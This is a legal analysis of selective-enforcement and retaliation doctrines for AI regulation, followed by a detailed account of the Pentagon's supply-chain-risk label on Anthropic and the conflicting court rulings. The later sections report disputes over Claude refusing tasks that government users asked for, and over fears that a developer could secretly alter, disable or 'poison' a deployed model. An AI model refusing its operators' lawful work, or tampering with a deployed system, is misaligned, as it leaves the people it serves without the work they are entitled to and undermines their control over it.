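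A developer could more plausibly argue that nobody yet knows what careful AI companies do. That argument might win an early case for a company that had followed its competitors' best practices, but it probably wouldn't get the whole law struck down. The duty also wouldn't stop a hostile attorney general from suing one careless developer and ignoring another. The sued developer would have to prove that the state had singled it out, which is a separate claim from vagueness and needs different evidence.

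The power to ban models is more vulnerable. A company would know about a ban before breaking it, but it might already have spent a billion dollars on training. People in Chicago similarly learned that they were loitering only when an officer told them to leave. The bigger problem is discretion. What counts as "unacceptable" depends on how much danger the public should tolerate in exchange for a useful product, and Gorsuch would say that legislators should decide this. A secretary could ban one model and allow a nearly identical one without contradicting the statute.

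The government would have serious replies. Congress can't list every danger in advance, and judges usually give officials more room on national security. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's power to regulate broadcasting in the "public interest", which is no clearer than "unacceptable risk". The power would also not be vague in every case, because almost anyone would find some models unacceptable, such as one that could guide an untrained person through making smallpox. A court might prefer to overturn one badly reasoned ban and leave the power in place.

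Even so, a court could well strike down the power as written, especially if it treated a model's output as protected speech, because officials who license speech need definite standards. The risk would be greater if the secretary could also fine companies for models released before any ban. Congress could make the power much safer by naming the harms that count, stating how likely they must be, and requiring the secretary to publish reasons that compare the banned model with similar models already on sale. If the secretary then banned one company's model but not a competitor's more dangerous one, a judge could at least ask for an explanation.

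## What a company must prove to show it was singled out

A company that can't get a vague law struck down can still argue that officials applied it unfairly. Suppose a state attorney general sues an AI developer for testing a new model for only three months, which the state considers less than reasonable care. The developer's chief executive had criticised the governor on television a few weeks before, and several competitors that also tested for three months have heard nothing from the state. The developer's two main arguments are unequal treatment, which violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and retaliation for speech, which violates the First Amendment. To prove unequal treatment, the developer usually needs a comparator, meaning a similarly situated company that officials treated better. The retaliation claim depends on why the attorney general sued.

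### Effect and purpose

The classic case of unequal treatment is *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886). San Francisco made it a crime to run a laundry in a wooden building without the consent of the city's board of supervisors, and gave the board no criteria for deciding. Yick Wo had run a laundry for 22 years, and the fire wardens had approved the building. The board refused consent to him and about 200 other Chinese applicants, but let about 80 people who were not Chinese run laundries in similar conditions. The Supreme Court held that officials violate equal protection when they apply a law "with an evil eye and an unequal hand", even if the law is fair on its face.

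Yick Wo had about 80 comparators, and few later claimants have had as many. In *Oyler v. Boles* (1962), prisoners serving life sentences under West Virginia's law on repeat offenders complained that many others had qualified for the same sentence but escaped it. The Court answered that "some selectivity" in enforcement is not unconstitutional in itself. The prisoners had to show that officials chose them on an unjustifiable basis, such as race or religion.

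*Wayte v. United States* (1985) made selective prosecution harder to prove. Hundreds of thousands of young men had failed to register for a possible military draft, but the government prosecuted only those who reported themselves or whom other people reported. David Wayte had written to officials that he would not register. The government knew its policy would mostly catch outspoken objectors like him, but the Court required proof that officials chose the policy because of that effect and not merely in spite of it. An attorney general who waits for complaints and press reports about AI companies before acting could rely on the same distinction, even though such a policy would fall hardest on the companies that talk most about their risks.

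A claimant must therefore prove both a discriminatory effect and a discriminatory purpose. *United States v. Armstrong* (1996) shows how hard the evidence is to get. Federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged Christopher Armstrong and several others, all Black, with conspiring to sell crack cocaine and with firearms offences. The defendants believed that prosecutors were choosing Black suspects for federal court, where crack sentences were much longer than in state court. They offered a study of 24 drug defendants from 1991, all Black, according to Quimbee's *United States v. Armstrong*. The trial judge ordered the government to produce records on similar cases, including the defendants' races.

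The government appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court, where Solicitor General Drew Days argued that a defendant should first have to make a "substantial threshold showing", including evidence about similarly situated people. The Court agreed by eight votes to one. Stojanovic (1997) explains in *Constitutional Law* that defendants need evidence that officials treated similar people differently even to obtain discovery, the stage at which a court makes each side hand over relevant documents. The 24 cases were not enough because they included nobody whom prosecutors had let off.

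How much the study proved depends on who else prosecutors could have charged. Suppose race played no part in their choices. If half the people selling crack in the area were Black, the chance that all 24 defendants would be Black was 0.5²⁴, or about 1 in 17 million. If nine in ten were Black, it was 0.9²⁴, or about 8%. The Court cited a national figure of more than 90%, but that figure counted people already sentenced for crack trafficking, so it partly reflected the charging decisions the defendants were questioning. The best evidence about who had avoided prosecution was in the government's files, which the defendants couldn't see until they had found some such evidence elsewhere.

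An AI developer could face the same problem, especially in California, where companies' incident reports are exempt from the public records law. It might also face a heavy burden of proof at the end of the case. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Smith v USA Petition for Writ of Certiorari* objected that one federal appeals court had demanded "clear and convincing" evidence of purpose and effect, well above the usual civil standard of more likely than not.

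### A class of one

Officials who dislike an AI company usually have reasons other than race or religion. Under *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), claimants in that position can sue as a "class of one", without belonging to any mistreated group. When Grace Olech asked her village to connect her home to the water supply, it wanted a 33-foot strip of her land for access, although it had asked other owners for 15 feet. She said officials were angry about an earlier lawsuit she had won. The Supreme Court let her sue, but she had to show that the village intentionally treated her differently from similarly situated people and had no rational basis for doing so.

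The Court limited this claim in *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), holding that public employees can't bring class-of-one claims because decisions about staff rest on many subjective judgements about individuals. Anup Engquist, who had lost her job at the department, had persuaded a jury that her bosses treated her worse than her colleagues for arbitrary and spiteful reasons. Chief Justice John Roberts compared such decisions to a traffic officer ticketing one driver on a road full of speeders. The driver has no class-of-one claim, but would still have an equal protection claim if the officer chose the driver by race.

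The ruling covered only public employment, but lower courts have applied its reasoning to police investigations, prosecutions and government contracts. A developer that was refused a licence despite meeting the published conditions has a case like Olech's, because a judge can compare its application with those conditions. One that objects to being investigated first is closer to the speeding driver. Vague wording puts more cases in the second group, because deciding whether a developer took "reasonable care" requires the kind of individual judgement that the Court was reluctant to second-guess.

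Even where the claim is available, few companies build frontier models, so comparators are scarce. Brookings put the number under California's SB 53 at five to eight. If there are eight, the company that the state sues has seven competitors. Suppose a fair comparison requires a company to match on three features: whether it has more than a billion users, whether it publishes its model's weights, and whether it has had an earlier accident. If half the competitors match on each feature, and the features are unrelated, the expected number of comparators is:

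7 × ½ × ½ × ½ = 0.875

Under the same assumptions, a restaurant that claims a health inspector singled it out could expect about 125 comparators in a city with 1,000 restaurants.

A precise rule makes it easier to find a comparator because fewer features matter. If the law gives companies 15 days to report an incident, any competitor that reported on day 20 is a plausible comparator, however many users it has. Under a duty of reasonable care, the attorney general can point to nearly any difference between two companies and say that it called for more testing. Each such difference shrinks the pool of possible comparators. Some of these differences will justify treating the companies differently, but an outsider often cannot tell which.

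### Suing one firm before its rivals

Companies accused of breaking competition law have long complained that their rivals do the same thing. Moog Industries, a maker of car parts, asked to delay an FTC order against its discriminatory prices until the agency had restrained its competitors. In *Moog Industries, Inc. v. FTC* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court left the timing to the FTC unless the agency committed a "patent abuse of discretion".

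The U.S. Supreme Court's *FTC v. Universal-Rundle Corp* (1967) applied the same test to a more sympathetic company. Universal-Rundle made bathroom and kitchen fixtures and gave discounts of about 10% to customers who bought a full truckload. The FTC found that this illegally hurt smaller customers, who couldn't afford to buy that much and had to compete with those who could. A month after the FTC ordered it to stop, Universal-Rundle asked for a delay while the agency investigated the whole industry. It offered evidence that its main competitors gave truckload discounts of about 18%. It had lost money for three years while the five leading manufacturers reported profits, and its market share was 5.75%, compared with 32% for the largest firm, according to the appeals court decision that ordered the FTC to investigate the industry first (OpenJurist, *352 F.2d 831*).

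The Supreme Court reversed that decision because Universal-Rundle had not shown that its competitors were breaking the law. A truckload discount was illegal only if some customers couldn't use it, competed with customers who could, and suffered enough from the difference to harm competition. So a competitor with a discount nearly twice as large might have done nothing wrong. Similarly, it would not be enough for an AI developer to prove that a competitor had tested for even less time, because less testing might have been reasonable for the competitor's model.

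The Court added that the FTC might be free to proceed even if every competitor had committed an identical violation. The agency had to decide how to "allocate its available funds and personnel", and it knew more than judges did about how a delay would harm the public. The only exception was that the FTC could not "arbitrarily destroy one of many law violators in an industry". This is narrow, because a company would have to show that others were breaking the law, that the choice was arbitrary, and that the order threatened to ruin it. A $1 million fine would not ruin a company with $500 million in revenue, but an order to withdraw its only model might.

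Courts have good reasons for this deference. If every defendant could demand that the agency charge its competitors first, an agency with ten investigators might never finish a case. Violators would also be safer the more common their violation was. Under a vague law, the first judgment also shows other companies what the law requires. In *Wayte*, the Court added that an inquiry into how officials choose their cases can reveal their enforcement policy. A company that learns which requirements an agency isn't checking may stop meeting them.

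But limited staff explains only why an agency brings a single case, not why it picks that company. The argument is also weaker in an industry with eight firms than in one with thousands. An attorney general worried about three-month tests could, with little work, send all eight developers the same questions and then investigate the worst answers. Thoroughly investigating even one frontier model might still occupy every AI specialist the state employs, so judges would be right to let the state take the cases one at a time. They have less reason to defer if the state never asks the other seven companies anything.

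### Retaliation for speech

A company can prove retaliation without identifying a similar company that was treated better. Under *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., it must show that the First Amendment protected its speech or other conduct, that officials did something that would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and that the protected speech or conduct caused the officials' action.

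Causation is usually the hardest to prove. Courts ordinarily use a two-step test from 1977, which Justice Samuel Alito describes in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gonzalez v. Trevino* (2024). The claimant first shows that the speech was a "substantial" or "motivating" factor in the decision. The officials can then win by showing that they would have made the same decision without it. The attorney general in the example could do so with a memo, written before the television interview, that recommended the lawsuit. A vague law helps the attorney general somewhat at this second step, because the state can easily show that it *could* have sued a company that kept quiet, but the attorney general has to show that it *would* have. If the state has never sued any of the quiet companies, that is good evidence for the developer, so comparators can still matter.

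A company that claims it was criminally charged in retaliation must prove more. William Moore ran a company that made machines for reading addresses on mail, and he lobbied against a postal service plan that favoured a different technology. Postal inspectors investigated, and a prosecutor charged Moore and the company. A judge threw out the charges after a six-week trial, and Moore sued the inspectors. In *Hartman v. Moore* (2006), the Supreme Court held that he had to prove both that the prosecutor would not have charged him but for the retaliation and that there was no probable cause, or reasonable grounds, for the charges. The inspectors may have wanted revenge, but the prosecutor made the decision to charge, and courts presume that prosecutors act properly. An AI developer that blames a governor for an attorney general's lawsuit would similarly have to connect the governor's motive to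 the attorney general's decision.

In *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019), the Court extended the probable-cause requirement to arrests, with an exception for offences that police usually ignore. It gave the example of an officer who arrests a critic of the police for jaywalking. The officer has probable cause, but the criticism is a much more likely explanation for the arrest. To use the exception, a claimant needs objective evidence that police did not arrest similar people who hadn't engaged in the same sort of speech.

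*Gonzalez* concerned what counts as objective evidence. Sylvia Gonzalez, a new member of a Texas city council, had helped organise a petition to remove the city manager. After a meeting, the mayor asked her to check her binder, where she found the petition. She later spent an evening in jail on a charge of removing a government record. She conceded probable cause, but she had reviewed ten years of cases in her county and found 215 felony indictments, none for anything similar. Most involved things like fake identity documents. The appeals court wanted examples of specific people who had mishandled a petition and escaped arrest. The Supreme Court called that "overly cramped", held that her survey was a permissible type of evidence, and sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether it was enough.

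The ruling helps anyone who can't find a near-identical comparator, but it may not help AI developers much. The Court gave particular weight to the absence of earlier enforcement when a prohibition is old and the conduct is not new. Neither condition holds when a state brings its first case under a law that took effect in 2026, about a model unlike any before it. Alito added that any arrest is the first of its kind if described narrowly enough, so judges have to choose a sensible level of detail.

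Vague wording hurts a company most when it has to show that officials lacked probable cause. A developer that met an exact 90-day testing rule can show that officials had no grounds for a charge. But if the rule requires reasonable care, a prosecutor who finds one expert in favour of longer testing probably has grounds, whatever the motive. FIRE, a free speech group, similarly complains on its *Gonzalez v. Trevino* case page that broad and vaguely worded criminal laws let police find a reason to arrest almost anyone.

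Officials reasonably fear that companies will use their own criticism of the government to portray ordinary enforcement as retaliation. Alito warned that a driver with an anti-police bumper sticker could blame the sticker for any traffic stop. AI executives often criticise governments, and a company that expected a lawsuit could start a public dispute so that it could later call the suit retaliation. Speech can also be legitimate evidence. If a chief executive boasts in an interview about cutting a test short, the attorney general can investigate because of the interview without retaliating.

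### Which rules apply to civil regulation

The main penalties in the state AI laws are civil, while several of these doctrines come from arrests and prosecutions.

| Rule | Where it comes from | In civil regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of discriminatory effect and purpose | Laundry permits, criminal cases | Applies |
| Comparator evidence before discovery | Federal prosecutions | Uncertain; some appeals courts have relaxed it even in criminal cases when the claim is against investigators |
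| Class-of-one claim | A village water connection | Applies, but is weak where a decision rests on individual judgement |
| Deference on which firm to pursue first | FTC orders | Applies, apart from a patent abuse of discretion |
| Two-step test for retaliation | Public employment | Applies |
| Proof that there was no probable cause | Prosecutions and arrests | Usually not required, but unsettled for civil lawsuits |

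The probable-cause requirement in the last row could decide many cases. In *DeMartini v. Town of Gulf Stream* (2019), the federal appeals court in Atlanta applied it to a Florida town's civil lawsuit against a woman the town accused of taking part in a scheme of abusive records requests. The ruling doesn't bind federal courts in California, New York or Illinois, but if they followed it, an attorney general with a plausible theory of carelessness could defeat most retaliation claims without explaining the decision to sue.

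The *Media Matters* case is more encouraging for companies. Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, reported in November 2023 that advertisements on X, Elon Musk's social network, had appeared beside antisemitic posts. In May 2025 the FTC sent it a 16-page demand for documents, covering its finances and how it judged news sources. The FTC did not explain what violation it was investigating, although the law requires it to. The FTC's chairman had earlier promised to stand up to "the radical left", and some of his senior staff had publicly insulted Media Matters. A trial judge blocked the demand, and the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to keep the block in place while the FTC appealed.

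The court did not ask whether the FTC had probable cause. It let Media Matters challenge the demand before the FTC enforced it, because Media Matters was already dropping stories and losing partners. An AI company might find such harm harder to prove, since its main business isn't journalism. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, the Supreme Court unanimously recognised in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* that subpoenas can cause First Amendment harm, which should make early challenges easier.

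The D.C. Circuit also stressed that the facts were unusual. It started from the presumption that agencies act in good faith, and warned that Media Matters would face "daunting legal hurdles" later in the case. Judge Justin Walker, who dissented, called the evidence of retaliation "sparse", according to *Appeals Court Backs Media Matters in FTC Subpoena Fight* in Today's General Counsel. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reports that the FTC withdrew the demand in April 2026 after reaching a settlement.

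Another regulator lost a similar case in November 2026. Judge Loren AliKhan blocked the FCC from starting an early review of the licences of ABC-owned television stations. Common Dreams' *Free Speech Advocates Say Ruling Against FCC Carries Lesson for Media Outlets* (2026) reports that the judge found evidence that the FCC's chairman had acted at President Trump's behest. ABC got the injunction without having to show that the FCC's "public interest" standard was too vague.

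Such victories are common at the moment. Reason's *ABC's victory is the latest in a long line of judicial rebukes* (2026), an opinion article critical of the president, cites a Reuters count from August of 75 rulings against the second Trump administration in 93 First Amendment cases. That rate, about 81%, overstates an ordinary company's chances, because people tend to sue when they have good evidence and officials in this administration have often announced their motives in public. An attorney general who dislikes a developer but never says so leaves a judge much less evidence of motive.

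### Pressure on a company's partners

Officials can also hurt a company indirectly, by pressuring the firms it does business with. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, the National Rifle Association (NRA) sued Maria Vullo, who ran New York's Department of Financial Services, alleging that she had pressed insurers and banks to drop it. According to the complaint, she told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing its other violations if it stopped insuring gun groups.

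In May 2024, the Supreme Court unanimously held that the NRA had plausibly alleged that Vullo coerced companies she regulated in order to punish or suppress the group's advocacy (SCOTUSblog, *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*). Some insurance policies linked to the NRA had broken New York law, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that Vullo was free to "pursue the conceded violations" (Deseret News, 2024). A real violation therefore doesn't excuse an official who uses the threat of enforcement to silence somebody else.

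The Court had assumed that the NRA's allegations were true, but The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) points out that the NRA still had to prove them. Before it had the chance, the appeals court in New York dismissed *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* in 2025, holding that Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law. This immunity doesn't prevent a judge from ordering an official to stop, and the Supreme Court's ruling makes it harder for later officials to claim that the law was unclear.

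New York's new AI office belongs to the department that Vullo ran, and AI developers depend on other companies for computing power, insurance and investment. A regulator that supervises those companies under broad rules can usually find a possible violation that it could offer to overlook. The developer may never learn of such an offer, since a supplier that has just avoided a fine has little reason to mention it. When officials apply pressure publicly, the developer can at least quote them in court. FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), which four other groups joined, quotes officials' statements to argue that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was retaliation and also threatened the company's partners and customers.

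## The Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic

Anthropic has taken that retaliation claim to two federal courts, which reached opposite conclusions. The dispute began when it refused to let the US military use its AI model, Claude, for every lawful purpose. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that excludes a supplier's products from specified government systems or contracts. In August 2026 a judge in San Francisco ruled the label illegal under one law, and in September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it under another.

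Both laws concern the security of government purchasing. Neither is an AI safety rule, and the Department did not accuse Anthropic of breaking one. The case matters here because officials used a power defined in terms of "risk" against a company that was publicly arguing with them, and judges then had to decide whether the definition covered the company and whether officials were punishing it for speaking.

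### From contract talks to the March 3 determination

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts the government's history with Anthropic. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms for military users forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The company had no technical means to enforce these terms and could not see how the military was using Claude.

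In autumn 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet run autonomous weapons reliably and that surveillance law had not been written with AI in mind. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services, so the demand was not aimed at Anthropic alone.

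Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, traded drafts for three months, and both sides argued their case in public. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile because one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential to national security.

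Amodei published his refusal on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, calling the firm a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". About an hour later Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and announced the designation, calling the decision final. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

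Michael's four-page memo on the risk came afterwards, dated Monday, March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on Tuesday. On Wednesday, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Later that week, the Department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

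Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to sue in two courts because only the D.C. Circuit can review decisions under the second. Lin's order and the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reproduce the statutes' definitions, which look alike but differ in a few important words.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
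| How | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| To what end | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" a national security system | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" an information technology product |
| Notice to the supplier | Not required in advance by the statute, but Congress must receive a discussion of less intrusive measures | Required in advance, with a chance to respond, unless national security is urgently at stake |

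Both statutes required Hegseth to determine in writing that excluding the company was necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures" were not reasonably available.

### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

On August 27, Judge Lin decided most of the California case in Anthropic's favour without a trial, because the main facts were undisputed. On the speech claim, she applied the two-step test from the previous section. Anthropic first had to show that its speech was a substantial motive. Lin relied on the two social media posts, which attacked the company's "rhetoric" and "ideology", and on Michael's memo, which said Anthropic had become a greater risk partly because it was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Michael also cited the contract terms, a role Anthropic allegedly wanted in approving operations, and a question its leaders had raised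 about one operation, but Lin read the memo as based mainly on the public dispute.

The government then had to show that it would have done the same to a company that refused quietly. Lin was not persuaded. The two restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone recording a security concern. The government's lawyers had also written that the Department feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said. If so, signing would not have removed the fear, and the refusal to sign could not fully explain the label. This argument is good but not conclusive, since officials can lose trust in a supplier during a negotiation and still distrust it whatever it signs.

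Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by acting before the company could respond. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it did not receive the March 3 determination itself until March 19, ten days after it sued. An earlier chance to respond could have changed the outcome, because Anthropic could have corrected a basic technical error in Michael's memo. The memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. According to Anthropic's undisputed evidence, it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Department has installed it. The government stopped defending the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a later version. Lin replied that many technology suppliers could do that if they wanted to, and that the Department tests each new version and decides when to install it.

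Lin held that § 3252 concerns covert acts by adversaries, not a supplier's open position on contract terms. Hegseth had stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but the record contained no discussion of any, and his letters to Congress left out the discussion the statute requires. The Department's own regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

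She also found the decision arbitrary, partly because the government kept treating Anthropic as trustworthy. Besides Michael's "very close" email, she cited April talks between Amodei and senior White House officials about working together on Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. According to news reports from about that time, the National Security Agency had begun using it.

Anthropic lost some claims. Lin rejected the argument that Trump's order exceeded the president's constitutional powers, because the company had cited the relevant purchasing statutes only in passing. She ruled for agencies that had taken no part, such as the Social Security Administration. On one claim she also ruled for five other agencies, including NASA, because they had not clearly made a final decision to drop Claude. She left the Department free to stop buying Claude by lawful means.

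### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the government

The Washington court refused on April 8 to suspend the § 4713 exclusion while it considered Anthropic's case. The judges weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against interfering with how the Department obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao focused on how unpredictable AI models are. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. On September 25 the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, with Katsas and Rao in the majority.

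Much of the case depended on the meaning of two verbs. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical article from a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court. The test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On the majority's reading, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating the model's design to deny a use of it, even if the developer does so openly and means well.

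The facts fitted that test more easily than they fitted a theory of sabotage. Katsas wrote that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation already under way overseas also left the Department unsure that the model would perform when needed.

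In Lin's account, what seem to be the same incidents look less serious. Claude had refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency on a fix. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the military operation while talking to a contractor, but Amodei later assured the Department that the company had no objection.

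Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. Using the majority's methods of interpretation and the law's legislative history, she concluded that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception. She objected that under the majority's definition, a contractor willing to enforce limits that the Department finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

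Both readings have support in the text. Lawyers usually take a general phrase at the end of a list to cover things like the items before it, and sabotage and malicious code are hostile acts, which favours Henderson's reading. But Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one item, and a person can "extract data" without malice, which favours the majority's. "Manipulate" is ambiguous more than vague, since in ordinary English a pilot manipulates the controls of a plane and a swindler manipulates a victim. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

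The majority's reading also makes the law very broad. Accounting software that stops working when the customer's licence expires denies a use by design, and so does almost any program with a usage limit. The Department would still have to find that excluding such a supplier was necessary and that no milder measure would work. But these requirements may not protect suppliers very well, because they involve judgements about national security, on which CCIA reports that the majority gave the Department "more deference".

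The D.C. Circuit thought the Department satisfied due process by promptly telling Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then giving the company a fair chance to contest them. Section 4713 expressly allows an agency head to delay notice when national security is urgently at stake.

### Speech or a refused contract term?

The majority accepted that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but it rejected the speech claim because it saw no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. In the extract that Reason published, Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had advocated limits on AI since its founding, and that the Department had responded by giving it a large contract. When Amodei published a long article in January calling for limits on AI weapons, the Department kept negotiating. It acted only after he refused the contract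 term. Katsas gave little weight to the insults in Hegseth's post, and noted that the post also called Anthropic's conduct a textbook case of how not "to do business" with the Pentagon.

The January article is the majority's best evidence, because officials who simply wanted to punish Anthropic's opinions could have done so then. Lin answered that the dispute had become much more public by late February, and that Hegseth first threatened the label only after heavy press coverage. The timing cannot show whether the government was responding to the refusal or the criticism, because Amodei refused the term and explained his objections in a single public statement the day before the government acted.

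The best comparison would be with a company that had refused the same term without speaking publicly about it, but neither court had one. OpenAI is the obvious alternative, since it announced its own Pentagon deal at about the time the Department broke with Anthropic. OpenAI had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" with the Department, which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. Anthropic would have strong evidence of selective enforcement if OpenAI kept equally firm limits and escaped the label. But if OpenAI accepted every lawful use, it differed from Anthropic in exactly the respect that the Department says mattered. Lin did not have to decide which was true, because Anthropic's claim was retaliation.

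### Would ending the contract have been enough?

The government's best argument is that a commander in the middle of an operation should not have to wonder whether a software supplier's terms forbid the next step. This concern would apply to any supplier with firm limits, even one with no hostility or intent to sabotage. Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Department in December that it would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the two red lines. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington, said in a statement from the institute that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but may not embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

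Anthropic's best reply is that the Department could have met this concern by ending the contract. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier, and after the designation Anthropic offered to keep providing its models at nominal cost during the changeover. The contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, whereas Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the lost revenue would be at least ten times the value of the contract. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, many worried about being associated with it.

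The government also had the option of a rule that applied to all suppliers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that a presidential memo in June required vendors to get official approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on. Such a rule addresses the fear of sudden interference without calling any company a security risk, though it doesn't help with tasks that a model was trained to refuse from the beginning.

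The government's lawyers answered that cancelling one contract would leave Claude in other defence contractors' systems. Lin replied that Michael never raised this in his memo, and that ordinary purchasing rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded firms. Her second point is weaker, because the rule she cited applies to companies that the government has already suspended, debarred or otherwise excluded, and it exempts off-the-shelf products. Ending Anthropic's contract would not have been enough to trigger it. The Department could have banned Claude in its contracts for sensitive systems, but that would have had much the same practical effect as the § 4713 exclusion, without the damaging label.

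The military had a reasonable case for keeping Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work. It had almost no case for forbidding a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude in its accounts department, and the government eventually conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic.

### Why the courts reached opposite results

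The rulings conflict partly because the two courts reviewed different actions. Lin considered Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's commercial ban as well as the § 3252 designation, while the D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion of Claude from the Department's supply chain. A dispute over one contract term explains that exclusion fairly well, but not why the agency that oversees housing finance also had to stop using Claude.

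Much of the remaining difference between the rulings comes from the statutes. A judge could hold, without contradiction, that Anthropic is not an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system under § 3252 but is a "person" who might "manipulate" a product under § 4713. The statutes also have different notice rules, although Lin based her due process ruling on the Constitution.

The cases also rested on different theories of the danger. In California, the government eventually relied on the fear that Anthropic would secretly tamper with a model, but it had no evidence that Anthropic planned to. The D.C. Circuit relied on restrictions that Anthropic openly admits to. The government can win on that theory without evidence of a plot, but only if the law covers open refusals as well as secret tampering, which again depends on the meaning of "manipulate". If Congress had written "subvert" in § 4713,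 as it did in § 3252, Henderson's reading would have been hard to reject, and Anthropic would probably have won in the D.C. Circuit without proving anything about motive.

The effect of deference is harder to judge. The majority said it was giving the Department more deference, while Lin wrote that even maximum deference could not turn Anthropic's conduct into a supply chain risk under § 3252. On the speech claim, both courts asked whether Anthropic's speech had caused the government's action. They looked at the same post and the same few weeks but drew opposite conclusions about what Hegseth was thinking. Neither the wording nor the choice of statute explains that difference.

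Loose wording therefore explains why the exclusion survived in Washington, but it does not explain officials' harshest actions. No statute authorized the commercial ban Hegseth announced, and a precise definition of supply chain risk would not have stopped him from posting it. Contractors began reconsidering their ties to Anthropic before any court had ruled.

### Where the cases stand

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, before either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of bad motive. Anthropic also argued that the ruling conflicts with Lin's and that Hegseth skipped the advance notice Congress required.

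On November 20, with the petition still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse relies on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

In California, Lin refused to suspend her ruling even for a week. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was expected to appeal. The government had already appealed her temporary March order to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

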